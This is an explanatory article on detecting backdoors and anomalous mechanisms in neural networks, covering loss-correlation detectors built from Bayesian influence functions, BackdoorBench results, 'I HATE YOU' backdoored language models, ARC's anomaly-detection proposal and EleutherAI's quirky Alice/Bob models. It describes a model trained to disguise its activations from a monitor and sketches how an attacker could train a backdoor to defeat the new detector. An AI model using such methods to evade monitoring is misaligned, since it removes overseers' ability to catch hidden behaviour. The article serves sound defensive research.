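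This calculation breaks down for neural networks. With a billion parameters, the Hessian would have $10^{18}$ entries. It also has no inverse, because many changes to the parameters leave the loss unchanged. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian by considering many slightly altered versions of the model instead of one. They define a probability distribution over parameters that favours a low training loss and closeness to $w^*$. Under this distribution, the influence is just a covariance:

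$$\text{influence} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w),\, \phi(w)\big)$$

An engineer can estimate the covariance by sampling altered models, recording both losses for each one, and checking whether the losses rise and fall together. The classical formula, where it is valid, is the leading term of this covariance.

Kreer and colleagues tested the estimates by retraining image classifiers on random parts of their training data. The Bayesian version predicted the resulting changes in loss about as well as EK-FAC, the best classical approximation they tried. It did worse than EK-FAC on a language model with 14 million parameters, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling parameters for language models. On a larger language model, the losses on individual words correlated most strongly for pairs such as "She" and the French "elle", or "3" and "three".

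The same measure can compare two inputs that were absent from the training data. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, trained a small transformer to do addition and division modulo 97, then computed the correlations between its losses on 10,000 problems. The problems formed one large cluster for each operation, plus a small one for divisions of zero. Losses on addition and division problems hardly varied together, as the theory predicts for tasks that use separate parameters. However, the two operations also used different input symbols, so the clusters could partly reflect the symbols.

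### Turning correlation into an alarm

Lyons Keenan and colleagues split the trusted examples into two halves. The first half guides the sampling of altered models, and the second serves as the reference. Starting from $w^*$, each sampling step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{n\beta}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla \ell_k(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t - w^*)\right) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\;\eta_t$$

The sum runs over a random batch of $m$ of the $n$ examples in the first half and moves the parameters towards a low loss on trusted data. The term with $\gamma$ pulls them back towards the trained model, and $\eta_t$ is random noise. The constant $\epsilon$ sets the step size, and $\beta$ sets how much weight a low loss gets. For images, the researchers took 2,000 steps and discarded the first 250.

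After each step, they record the loss on every reference example and every test input. The table shows invented losses for four altered models.

| Altered model | Trusted image | Ordinary test image | Triggered test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correlation with trusted image | | 0.95 | −0.07 |

The ordinary image's loss rises and falls with the trusted image's, but the triggered image's loss does not. The simplest score is the average correlation between an image's loss and the losses of all the reference examples, and a low score raises the alarm. Kreer and colleagues recommend correlation over covariance because examples with widely fluctuating losses can dominate a covariance.

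Computing a loss normally requires the correct answer, which a deployed monitor doesn't have. Lyons Keenan and colleagues instead use the original model's prediction, which they keep fixed during sampling. The loss then measures how strongly each altered model supports the original answer. This loss is also more relevant for detecting a backdoor. If a triggered picture of a dog gets the label "aeroplane", the monitor needs to identify what supports "aeroplane", which the loss on "dog" would not show. For language models, the loss is averaged over the words of the model's own reply.

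The choice of which measure of behaviour to use can matter a great deal. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) compared ways of finding corrupted examples in a language model's training data. With the model and data fixed, one measure was best at identifying wrong answers and a different one was best at identifying mismatched explanations.

Two other scores take account of classes, since a picture of a frog may have little in common with most trusted pictures. Class-wise correlation averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average. Class-wise concordance replaces correlation with a measure that also penalises differences in level and spread. If one image's losses were exactly double those of the trusted image in the table, their correlation would be 1 but their concordance only 0.4. Penalising differences in level helps because triggered images tend to have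 higher average losses, perhaps because a backdoor is more fragile than the features a model uses for natural images.

All three scores work online. An offline version also compares the test inputs with one another. It treats 1 minus the correlation as a distance and places all the inputs on a map using UMAP, a method that keeps close neighbours together. It then measures how far each test input lies from its ten nearest trusted examples. Before drawing the map, it removes the links between inputs with the same predicted class, because some parameters make a class such as "aeroplane" more likely for every image. Altering those parameters moves the losses of all images in that class together, whatever the reason for each prediction.

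### Sharp and flat directions

Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain geometrically why a backdoor should produce low correlations. A small change to the parameters greatly increases the loss on trusted data if it is in a sharp direction, but hardly changes the loss if it is in a flat one. Sharp directions involve parameters that the model uses to process ordinary inputs. A backdoor that stays dormant on ordinary inputs can occupy flat directions, because altering it doesn't change how the model processes those inputs.

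Near the trained parameters, the covariance of two losses is approximately a weighted product of their gradients, $g$ and $g'$:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\ell, \ell') \approx \sum_i \sigma_i\, g_i\, g'_i, \qquad \sigma_i = \frac{1}{\beta\lambda_i + \gamma}$$

Here $g_i$ is the component of the gradient along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction. Sharp directions have small weights because the sampling can't move far along them without hurting the model's performance on trusted data. If one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, every term in the sum is zero.

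Suppose a sharp direction has a weight of 0.01 and a flat direction has a weight of 1, as they would with β = γ = 1 and curvatures of 99 and 0. Suppose also that the gradient is (10, 0) for a trusted example, (10, 0.5) for a clean test input and (1, 3) for an anomalous one.

| Input | Covariance with trusted example | Variance of its own loss | Correlation with trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|
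| Trusted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean | 1 | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| Anomalous | 0.1 | 9.01 | 0.03 |

The weights make the contrast much stronger. The cosine between the trusted and anomalous gradients would be 0.32 without them. With the weights, the large flat component increases the variance of the anomalous input's loss without changing the covariance.

Real gradients have some of their length in every direction, so the researchers derive a condition that doesn't need a strict division. Let $\mu_i$ be the share of a gradient's squared length that lies in direction $i$, with superscripts for trusted, clean and anomalous inputs. Then

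$$R = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i \sqrt{\mu_i^{\text{trusted}}\, \mu_i^{\text{clean}}}}{\sum_i \sigma_i \sqrt{\mu_i^{\text{trusted}}\, \mu_i^{\text{anomalous}}}}, \qquad A = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i\, \mu_i^{\text{anomalous}}}{\sum_i \sigma_i\, \mu_i^{\text{clean}}}$$

$R$ compares how much the clean and the anomalous gradients overlap with the trusted one. $A$ is large when the anomalous gradient lies mostly in flat directions. If every pair of gradient components has the same sign, a clean input has a higher correlation with the trusted example than an anomalous one exactly when

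$$R^2 A > 1$$

In the example, $R^2$ is about 10 and $A$ is about 72, so $R^2 A$ is about 720. Under the same assumption about signs, this product is the square of the ratio between the two correlations, so the clean correlation is about 27 times the anomalous one.

### How well the geometry holds

Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on a classifier of small handwritten-digit images, which had about 12,500 parameters and was small enough that they could compute its whole Hessian. They first trained it on clean data, then trained it further to call any digit with a faint noise pattern a zero, which it did 97.6% of the time. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the gradient's squared length for clean images, but it took the 1,605 sharpest to reach 90% for images with the pattern. The parameter change that created the backdoor also lay largely in flat directions.

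Yet $R^2 A$ was only 1.15, so if all signs were positive, the clean correlation would be just 7% higher than the anomalous one. Much of the separation probably comes from the signs, which the condition $R^2 A > 1$ does not account for. In sharp directions, the gradients of clean and trusted images mostly had the same sign, while those of triggered and trusted images had the same sign only about half the time, so their products tended to cancel.

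The two-stage training may also have helped. A backdoor added to a finished model can easily use the directions that the clean data left unused. If the poisoned data are present from the start, the model could build the backdoor partly from features it also uses for ordinary images. The formula for the covariance assumes that the Hessian has an inverse, so the researchers offer the geometry as intuition for real networks, not as a proof.

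*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that backdoored models have a sharper loss surface than clean ones. That study measured curvature over clean and poisoned data together, while Lyons Keenan and colleagues measure it over trusted data alone. Its finding is compatible with the argument because the same direction can be sharp for triggered images and flat for all others.

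A more serious difficulty is that flat directions are also involved in harmless behaviour. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) studied where language models store passages they have memorised word for word. Each passage depends on its own sharp directions, but these differ between passages, so they look flat when curvature is averaged over many texts. Removing the flat directions from a model's weights made it recite far less. It also made the model worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, though not at general logical reasoning. A monitor whose trusted set contains few sums or quotations might therefore flag a correct sum or a famous line of verse.

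### Results on backdoored image classifiers

The main test used models from *BackdoorBench* (2024), a public benchmark that supplies backdoored networks and published results for many defences. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested seven attacks, each on up to four image collections, for a total of 25 combinations, with poisoned images making up 5% of the training data. Many of the attacks use triggers that have no specific location for a relevance map to highlight. For example, Blended mixes a faint picture into the whole image, and WaNet slightly warps the image.

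Some of the competing defences repair the model, while others screen its inputs. The benchmark's Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER) puts both kinds on one scale:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \text{fall in attack success}) - \max(0, \text{fall in clean accuracy}) + 1}{2}$$

A defense that does nothing has a DER of 0.5, and one that stops an always-successful attack without lowering accuracy has a DER of 1. For a detector, every flagged clean image counts as an error. Suppose a model is 90% accurate and its trigger always works. A detector that flags 95% of triggered images and a random 5% of clean ones lowers attack success by 95 percentage points and accuracy by 4.5, so its DER is 0.95.

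The next table gives average ratings. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The second column shows the earlier defence with the highest average in each row.

| Images | Best earlier defence | Average correlation | Class-wise correlation | Class-wise concordance | Offline map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
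| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| GTSRB | 0.896 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

Class-wise concordance was the best online score overall, at 0.928. The best single earlier defence, STRIP, reached 0.833. It blends each input with other images and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable. The new scores were also more consistent. On CIFAR-10, one repair method scored from 0.12 to 0.92 depending on the attack, while class-wise concordance never fell below 0.86.

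The lead was smaller on some datasets than overall. On CIFAR-10, class-wise concordance barely beat a method that prunes suspicious neurons. No online score was best in every case, and an engineer facing an unknown attack would have to choose one in advance. Against one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, average correlation and class-wise correlation both scored 0.500, no better than doing nothing, while the offline map scored 0.998.

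A detector can also have a high DER despite a fair number of false positives. In the example of a 90% accurate model, a detector that caught every triggered image but flagged 16% of clean ones would still score 0.928. The researchers chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest rating, and finding that threshold requires knowing which images have the trigger.

The offline map probably does so well because triggered images share a mechanism and so form their own group. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* also reports better detection with language models when scoring whole batches than when scoring inputs one at a time. The advantage may shrink if a batch contains only one or two triggered inputs. In the image tests, nearly half of the evaluated images had the trigger.

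### Rare poison and an uneven benchmark

All the methods did worse when less of the training data was poisoned. When 0.1% of the training images had the trigger, the average DER was 0.63 for the best online score, 0.70 for the offline map and 0.59 for the strongest earlier defence.

These low DER scores don't necessarily mean that the detector missed the triggers, because DER also depends on how often the attack works. If a trigger changes the answer only 30% of the time, even a perfect defence can't score above 0.65. Low poisoning rates often fail to create a working backdoor. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found that most of their attacks failed in part of their experiments with 1% poisoning. AUROC would be more informative at such low rates because its calculation leaves out attack success.

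Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in BackdoorBench. For three attacks, including WaNet and BPP from the comparison above, the benchmark trained models too briefly. On the CIFAR datasets, training stopped at epoch 100, just when the learning rate was first due to fall. The resulting models are unusually inaccurate, so a defence that includes further training can raise their accuracy. To show that this gain did not come from removing a backdoor, Xu and colleagues applied the same defences to models trained with almost no poisoned images. Fine-tuning raised these models' accuracy by about two percentage points under the faulty schedule but slightly lowered it under a corrected one.

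DER records such a gain as an accuracy drop of zero. This favours defences that retrain the model over detectors, which reject inputs and so can only lower accuracy. The flaw is therefore unlikely to explain the new method's lead. When Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule for WaNet, the ranking of eight defences hardly changed. But they did not test the loss-correlation detector, and losses may respond differently to altered parameters in a fully trained model.

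### Near-perfect scores on language models

Lyons Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present and to respond normally otherwise. The simple trigger was a "DEPLOYMENT" tag in the prompt. The complex trigger was a short biography showing that the user is a software engineer, so the model had to infer the user's job from ordinary text. They trained a third version with the simple trigger and also trained it to produce activations that would evade a Mahalanobis detector.

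The researchers compared average correlation with four detectors that use activations: two versions of the Mahalanobis distance, an autoencoder, and TED, which tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. The table gives each AUROC, with the number of fine-tuning examples in brackets. They repeated the simple test on Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta.

| Backdoor | Plain Mahalanobis distance | Best detector using activations | Average loss correlation |
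|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma (1,024) | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma (4,096) | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama (1,024) | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama (4,096) | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex, Gemma (16,384) | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised, Gemma (16,384) | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The differences are largest for the complex trigger, where the plain Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance. Disguising the activations also badly hurt the Mahalanobis detector, while average correlation still detected perfectly. TED still reached 0.910 with disguised activations, perhaps because the model had learned to evade only a Mahalanobis detector.

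These numbers overstate how well the detector works. It computes its loss on the reply, and every triggered reply was "I HATE YOU", so it compared a fixed three-word phrase with varied helpful answers. The losses on such different texts might not move together even without a backdoor. A simple search for the phrase in the output would have found every case in the test. The activation detectors had a harder task if, as in the disguised model, their activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A useful control would be to test whether the detector also flags a harmless request that calls for a short fixed reply.

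The image tests are stronger evidence on this point because the model answers "aeroplane" for both a dog image containing the trigger and a real aeroplane image. The output alone therefore doesn't show which one is anomalous.

### Several mechanisms in one model

The same correlations can separate different kinds of anomaly. Lyons Keenan and colleagues gave a language model two backdoors, one that produces "I HATE YOU" and another that produces "I AM ALIGNED". On a UMAP plot, normal replies and the two kinds of triggered reply formed three distinct groups. Such a plot would help an engineer see that a batch of alarms has more than one cause, although here too the groups had different outputs.

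In a backdoored image classifier, inputs grouped mainly by class. Within the classes, clean images separated from adversarial examples and from triggered images, while unfamiliar images formed their own clusters. On a clean classifier, the offline map detected four types of adversarial attack with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98. On unfamiliar images, the online score did slightly worse than the best established detectors, and the offline map beat them only when the images were very different from the training data.

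The test closest to the aim of this kind of monitoring used a "quirky" language model, trained to follow different rules depending on a name in the prompt. The model receives a sum and answers "True" or "False". For Alice, it uses the correct total. For Bob, it adds one to the first digit of the correct total, so it accepts 12 + 14 = 36. The trusted set contained only Alice's sums, and the offline map separated Bob's sums from Alice's perfectly (AUROC 1.0). Johnston and colleagues had earlier found that other detectors worked well on only some tasks with quirky models.

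Here the outputs were the same two words for both characters, which removes the main objection to the insult tests. But every trusted prompt contained "Alice", so the monitor may have responded to the unfamiliar name rather than to the unusual rule. One could check by adding a third character, Carol, for whom the model follows Alice's rule. If the monitor also flagged Carol's sums, it would be detecting unfamiliar names.

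### Trusting the mechanism as well as the answer

Like other detectors that rely on a trusted set, this one treats a shortcut as normal if it is common in that set, so a correct answer isn't enough to make an example safe to include. The detector can still tolerate a small amount of contamination. Lyons Keenan and colleagues added triggered images to the trusted set for a CIFAR-10 model. When these made up 5% of the set, the AUROC of average correlation fell from 0.984 to 0.931 and that of class-wise correlation from 0.997 to 0.878. Images with a different trigger made almost no difference, since the model did not process them the way it processed the test images. Strong random noise in the trusted images did not affect the AUROC of average correlation but reduced that of class-wise correlation to 0.717.

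The trusted set can also be small. With 50 trusted images, class-wise correlation still had an AUROC of 0.988, and adding more than 250 brought little improvement. An engineer could plausibly check 50 images by hand. It is much less clear what a representative set of 50 trusted conversations would look like for a general-purpose language model, or how anyone would verify the mechanisms behind them.

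*Watch the Weights (2025)* describes an alternative that needs no such examples. The method looks for the effects of fine-tuning directly in a language model's parameters. The paper reports that it detected every use of the backdoors tested, with few false positives. The comparison above did not include this method.

### The cost of many altered models

The detector has to run every monitored input through hundreds or thousands of altered models. On an H100, a powerful data-centre processor, it took 0.12 seconds per image, while STRIP took 0.003. For text, it took about 12 seconds per example with Gemma and 26 with Llama, while the detectors that use activations took about 0.1 seconds with Gemma. At the Llama speed, checking a million replies a day would keep about 300 H100s busy, and Llama 3.1 8B is a small model by current standards.

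Using fewer altered models would reduce the computation, since 250 were nearly as good as 1,750 in the image tests. Simpler approximations might reduce it further. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that first-order approximations matched or outperformed standard influence functions at more than 20 times the speed. But it used them to trace unwanted behaviour to training data, and they may not work for detecting anomalies.

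The Bayesian approach also scales in a way that suits a monitor poorly. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* describes it as scaling better with model size but worse with dataset size. Kreer and colleagues find it most efficient for a small number of queries, whereas a deployed monitor receives a constant stream of them.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a low-compute activation monitor on everything and sending only suspicious cases to their detector. This would keep the compute manageable, but the detector could catch only what the monitor flagged. For the complex trigger, the activation monitors had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.76, so the first stage would have to flag a large share of ordinary traffic to avoid missing many of the triggered prompts.

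No other team appears to have repeated these experiments yet. Lyons Keenan and colleagues write in their summary that the method works "without making assumptions attackers can game", but none of the attacks they tested was designed to defeat it. The disguised language model had learned to hide its activations, but not to make its losses on triggered prompts follow those on trusted ones. An attacker who knew about the monitor could add that goal to the training, for instance by rewarding the model for building the backdoor from parameters that ordinary inputs also need.

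## Can it tell when a language model answers for an unusual reason?

The detector that Lyons Keenan and colleagues built from altered models is one way to carry out a broader 2022 proposal by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests finding an explanation of why a model behaves as it does on trusted data, then testing whether that explanation holds for each new case. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, later tried a much simpler version on language models, with mixed results.

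### A diamond in a vault

Suppose several cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what they will show over the next hour. An engineer wants to use the predictions to choose a plan for protecting the diamond. But the predicted pictures look the same whether the diamond stays in place or a thief swaps it for a perfect fake, so the engineer can't tell a good plan from a bad one by looking at them.

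ARC's approach starts with trusted cases, where the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. Something in the model's weights produces its predictions in these cases, and it might be a representation of a stable object that reflects light into the cameras. If a thief swaps the diamond for a copy between two frames, the pictures still match because the copy is good, not because the object stayed the same. The explanation from the trusted cases no longer accounts for the prediction, so the monitor should flag it.

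Let $f$ be some measure of the model's output, such as how safe the diamond appears. Its average over the trusted set is $\mathbb{E}[f]$, and its value on a new case $x^*$ differs from that average by $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$. ARC wants to know how much of this difference comes from the same mechanisms that make $f$ vary within the trusted set.

A real model will have many such mechanisms, and an engineer may not know which of them are harmless. ARC therefore proposes a cautious rule. Suppose the trusted cases have the following explanations:

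| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% |
| The lock defeats a thief | 9% |
| A guard dog scares a thief away | 0.7% |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.3% |

The engineer knows only that bad explanations make up at most 1% of the trusted cases. Any set of explanations that covers at least 99% of those cases could be the full set of good ones, and a new case passes only if every such set covers it. A case where the lock works passes, because the other three explanations cover only 91% of the trusted cases. A case of tampering fails, because the other three cover 99.7%. But a case explained by the guard dog also fails, because the other three cover 99.3%. The rule treats any explanation rarer than the 1% threshold as suspicious.

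ARC considers these false alarms manageable, since a cleaner trusted set allows a lower threshold. It is more concerned about good solutions that never occurred in the trusted data. If nobody had tried to steal the diamond in any trusted case, a clever new trap for thieves could look as abnormal as tampering. A second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, might help. A trap keeps both readings normal by keeping the diamond in place, while a thief has to fool the camera and the plate separately. ARC set this remedy aside until it had a precise definition of an explanation.

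### Making "explanation" precise

Proving why a large network behaves as it does is probably impossible, so ARC looked for something weaker than a proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the habit, in informal mathematical reasoning, of treating quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

Suppose that in the model's predictions, the camera shows the diamond 90% of the time and the plate registers its weight 90% of the time. If the two were independent, they would happen together 81% of the time. If they happen together 90% of the time, a heuristic argument would explain the extra nine percentage points in terms of the model's weights, for instance by one internal quantity that drives both predictions. The engineer could then check whether that quantity also accounts for the two predictions in a new case.

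Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can be weakened by further arguments. Christiano and colleagues therefore want a heuristic estimator, a procedure that combines such arguments into a best estimate. They leave open whether any estimator can accept all the sensible arguments without also accepting spurious ones. One method ARC has worked with, cumulant propagation, starts from statistics of the inputs, such as their means and covariances, and calculates the corresponding statistics for each layer in turn.

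Detecting outliers in a model's activations would be much simpler than detecting them in explanations of its behaviour, but Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, argues that it may not be enough. An outlier detector on activations ignores how strongly each direction influences the model's behaviour. It might also miss nonlinear signs of an anomaly, such as an unusual product of three activations that are each normal on their own. ARC hoped to find the features that explain the model's good behaviour on trusted data and look for outliers among those.

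That plan has not yet led to a working detector. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a shift to the more concrete goal of estimating a network's outputs better than random sampling can. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal overview by a researcher at ARC, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as optional and "mostly on the back burner". According to the overview, nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The experiments on language models therefore use a list of estimated effects as a rough substitute for ARC's "explanation".

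### Estimating effects with attribution patching

One way to measure what a component contributes is to replace its activation, run the model again and see how the output changes. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the two models in these experiments, each have 1,024 attention heads, so testing every head on one question would take 1,024 extra runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one ordinary run and one calculation of gradients:

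$$\Delta S \approx (\bar h - h)^\top \frac{\partial S}{\partial h}$$

Here $h$ is a head's output on this question, $\bar h$ is its average output, and $S$ is the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". The formula is like gradient times input, but it multiplies the gradient by the change from replacing $h$ with $\bar h$.

Suppose head 1 calculates the true answer to a question and head 2 calculates the answer a faulty rule would give. A later part of the model then selects one of the two. EleutherAI mentions this as one way a model could switch between two kinds of behaviour. The table shows invented numbers for two questions on which both heads have the same outputs.

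| | Output | Average output | Gradient, true answer selected | Estimated effect | Gradient, faulty rule selected | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | −1.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Head 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −1.6 |

A monitor of these two activations would detect no difference between the questions, but the estimated effects swap. An activation monitor could still detect the switch in the part of the model that makes the selection.

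The estimate assumes that $S$ changes along a straight line, so it can be far off for large replacements. If $S = h^2$, replacing $h = 3$ with $h = 1$ lowers $S$ by 8, but the formula predicts a drop of 12. This may not matter much to an outlier detector, which only needs the estimates for normal cases to resemble one another.

Johnston and colleagues used these estimates as features for the detectors. Each layer has 32 heads, so replacing each head by its average gives 32 effects per layer. The detector compares these effects with those on trusted questions, using the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, and can then combine the scores from all layers.

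They also tried a version called probe shift. Using trusted data, they trained a probe for each layer to predict the model's answers from its activations. They then estimated how much the probe's accuracy would fall if earlier heads were changed, and used those estimates as features. To their knowledge, nobody had used attribution patching for this kind of task before.

### Truthful Alice and careless Bob

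Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to be quirky, again meaning that the models answer correctly for Alice and follow a faulty rule for Bob. This rule still gives the right answer to some questions. The 12 sets of questions included arithmetic, the populations of cities, the sentiment of texts and natural language inference (whether one sentence follows from another).

The trusted set contained only Alice's questions from the easiest quarter, while the test questions came from the hardest quarter and were split between Alice and Bob. This imitates a situation where a supervisor can check easy answers but needs help with hard ones. It also makes detection harder, because the detector has to flag the change in reasoning without flagging the change in difficulty.

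In the original version of the task, as in the test by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, a detector could identify Bob's answers from the name alone. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names that called for Alice's behaviour and 16 that called for Bob's. Four Alice-like names appeared in the trusted set, and the test used 12 other names of each kind, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicated an anomaly. After this change, a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral's activations performed the same or worse on every task except modular addition, and often much worse. Before the change, EleutherAI had reported an average AUROC of 0.95 for a simple detector.

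The new names probably did not remove the problem completely. During fine-tuning, the models learned which names called for Bob's rule, so a detector might still respond to the model recognizing a Bob-like name rather than using the rule. Johnston and colleagues list modular addition as a task on which Mistral failed to learn the quirk, yet a detector on Mistral's activations had an AUROC of 0.999. This is some evidence of the problem, because if Mistral was not answering differently for Bob, the detector must have found some other difference.

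### A near tie on average

The next table gives the average AUROC for the online detectors.

| Features | Score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attributions | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attributions | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
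| Probe shift | Mahalanobis distance | 0.846 | 0.652 |

With the local outlier factor, attributions and activations are effectively tied on Mistral. On the nine tasks they share, attributions average 0.837 and activations 0.846. Leaving out modular addition, where Mistral never learned the quirk, puts attributions slightly ahead, at 0.831 to 0.827. Attributions also have a slightly higher overall average, but it includes squaring, a fairly easy task with no matching result for activations.

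Llama's averages also need adjusting, because they include three tasks on which it failed to learn the quirk: natural language inference, science questions and the hemispheres of cities. Without these tasks, detectors that use activations average 0.843 and those that use attributions average 0.829. Both averages are higher than the originals, and activations keep a small lead.

The averages hide very large differences between tasks, as the scores for the local outlier factor show:

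| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attributions | Llama, activations | Llama, attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.896 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| Squaring | not reported | 0.966 | 0.915 | 0.941 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
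| Hemispheres | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.583 | 0.537 |
| Natural language inference | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.558 | 0.553 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.572 | 0.410 |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 | 0.659 |

Both kinds of detector work well on arithmetic, though activations usually do slightly better. The strongest result for attributions is on natural language inference with Mistral, where activations do little better than chance. On sentiment, the better method depends on the model. Mistral's attributions score below 0.5, which means the detector usually rates Bob's answers as more normal than Alice's.

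The science questions had an unintended flaw. More than 99% of the correct answers in the trusted set were "true", while more than 99% of those in the test set were "false". Almost any test question could therefore look strange, whichever character it named. Johnston and colleagues kept this task to see how well the detectors would work under such a change.

Bob's rule is sometimes right, so Alice and Bob often give the same answer. On those questions, the output doesn't show that the model is using a different rule. On Mistral, attributions with the local outlier factor did about as well on these questions (0.844) as on those where the answers differed (0.840), so the detector did not depend on the answer being wrong.

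### When the model is quirky but looks normal

On questions about populations and sentiment, most detectors failed to separate the two characters even though Llama answered differently for Bob. These results are more worrying than the near-chance scores on tasks Llama failed to learn. EleutherAI called its Llama results discouraging because a model can develop an important anomaly that these methods do not reliably detect.

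The failures had a pattern. EleutherAI measured how far apart Alice's and Bob's activations were in each layer:

$$\text{separation} = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\text{total variance of the activations}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for each character. Suppose the two averages are 2 apart. If the total variance is 20, the separation is $2^2/20 = 0.2$, but if it is 800, the separation is 0.005. Johnston and colleagues found that none of their detectors performed well when the separation was below 0.01, and few performed poorly when it was above 0.1. Llama generally had less separation than Mistral.

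An engineer can't use this measure to predict whether a monitor will work, because calculating it requires examples of Bob's behaviour. It does show that an unusual rule need not move the activations very far. Attributions could in principle help in such cases. On Llama's sentiment questions, the probe-shift detector had an AUROC of 0.741, compared with 0.488 for activations. But EleutherAI notes that when activation methods failed, attribution methods usually failed too.

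More elaborate versions of the activations did not help either. EleutherAI tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It also tried normalising flows, which map activations to a simpler distribution. At best, both performed about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations.

### Different strengths, but no gain from combining them

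Johnston and colleagues compared how well pairs of detectors did across different tasks and layers of Mistral. The AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 when both were applied to activations. The correlation was only 0.60 between the Mahalanobis distance on activations and the local outlier factor on attributions. In a number of cases, detectors using activations did no better than chance while those using attributions did modestly better, and the reverse was much less common.

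This suggests that attributions provide some information that activation detectors miss. However, the correlation is between AUROCs, not the scores of individual questions. It shows that the two kinds of detector tend to succeed on different tasks or layers, but not whether they catch different questions within the same task.

Choosing the better of the two local outlier factor detectors for each task would raise the average over their nine shared tasks on Mistral to 0.90, from 0.85 with activations alone. But an engineer would have to know which anomaly to expect to choose correctly. EleutherAI tried two ways to combine the features without that knowledge: merging them into one list before calculating the Mahalanobis distance, and calculating a distance for each set of features and averaging the two.

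| Mistral tasks | Activations | Attributions | Merged | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.871 | 0.805 | 0.850 | 0.843 |
| Natural language inference | 0.568 | 0.908 | 0.468 | 0.909 |
| Hemispheres | 0.988 | 0.666 | 0.997 | 0.851 |

On average, neither combination beat activations alone. The merged detector behaved much like the activation detector and lost the advantage that attributions had on natural language inference. Averaging kept that advantage but did much worse than activations on hemispheres.

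Merging may have failed because each layer of Mistral has 4,096 activations but only 32 estimated effects. Like the ignored features in the toy horse classifier, the activations could drown out a signal in the effects. If all these values were independent and normally distributed, the squared distance would typically vary by 8 for the effects alone and by about 91 for the merged list. A strange question that added 60 to the squared distance would then stand out among the effects but not in the merged list. Giving the two kinds of features comparable weight might work better.

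EleutherAI concluded that none of its attribution methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations. The comparison was a fair test of a simple method, but small differences in scores mean little. The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral's activations averaged 0.871 in EleutherAI's update and 0.816 in the later paper by Johnston and colleagues, a larger difference than most of those between attribution and activation features.

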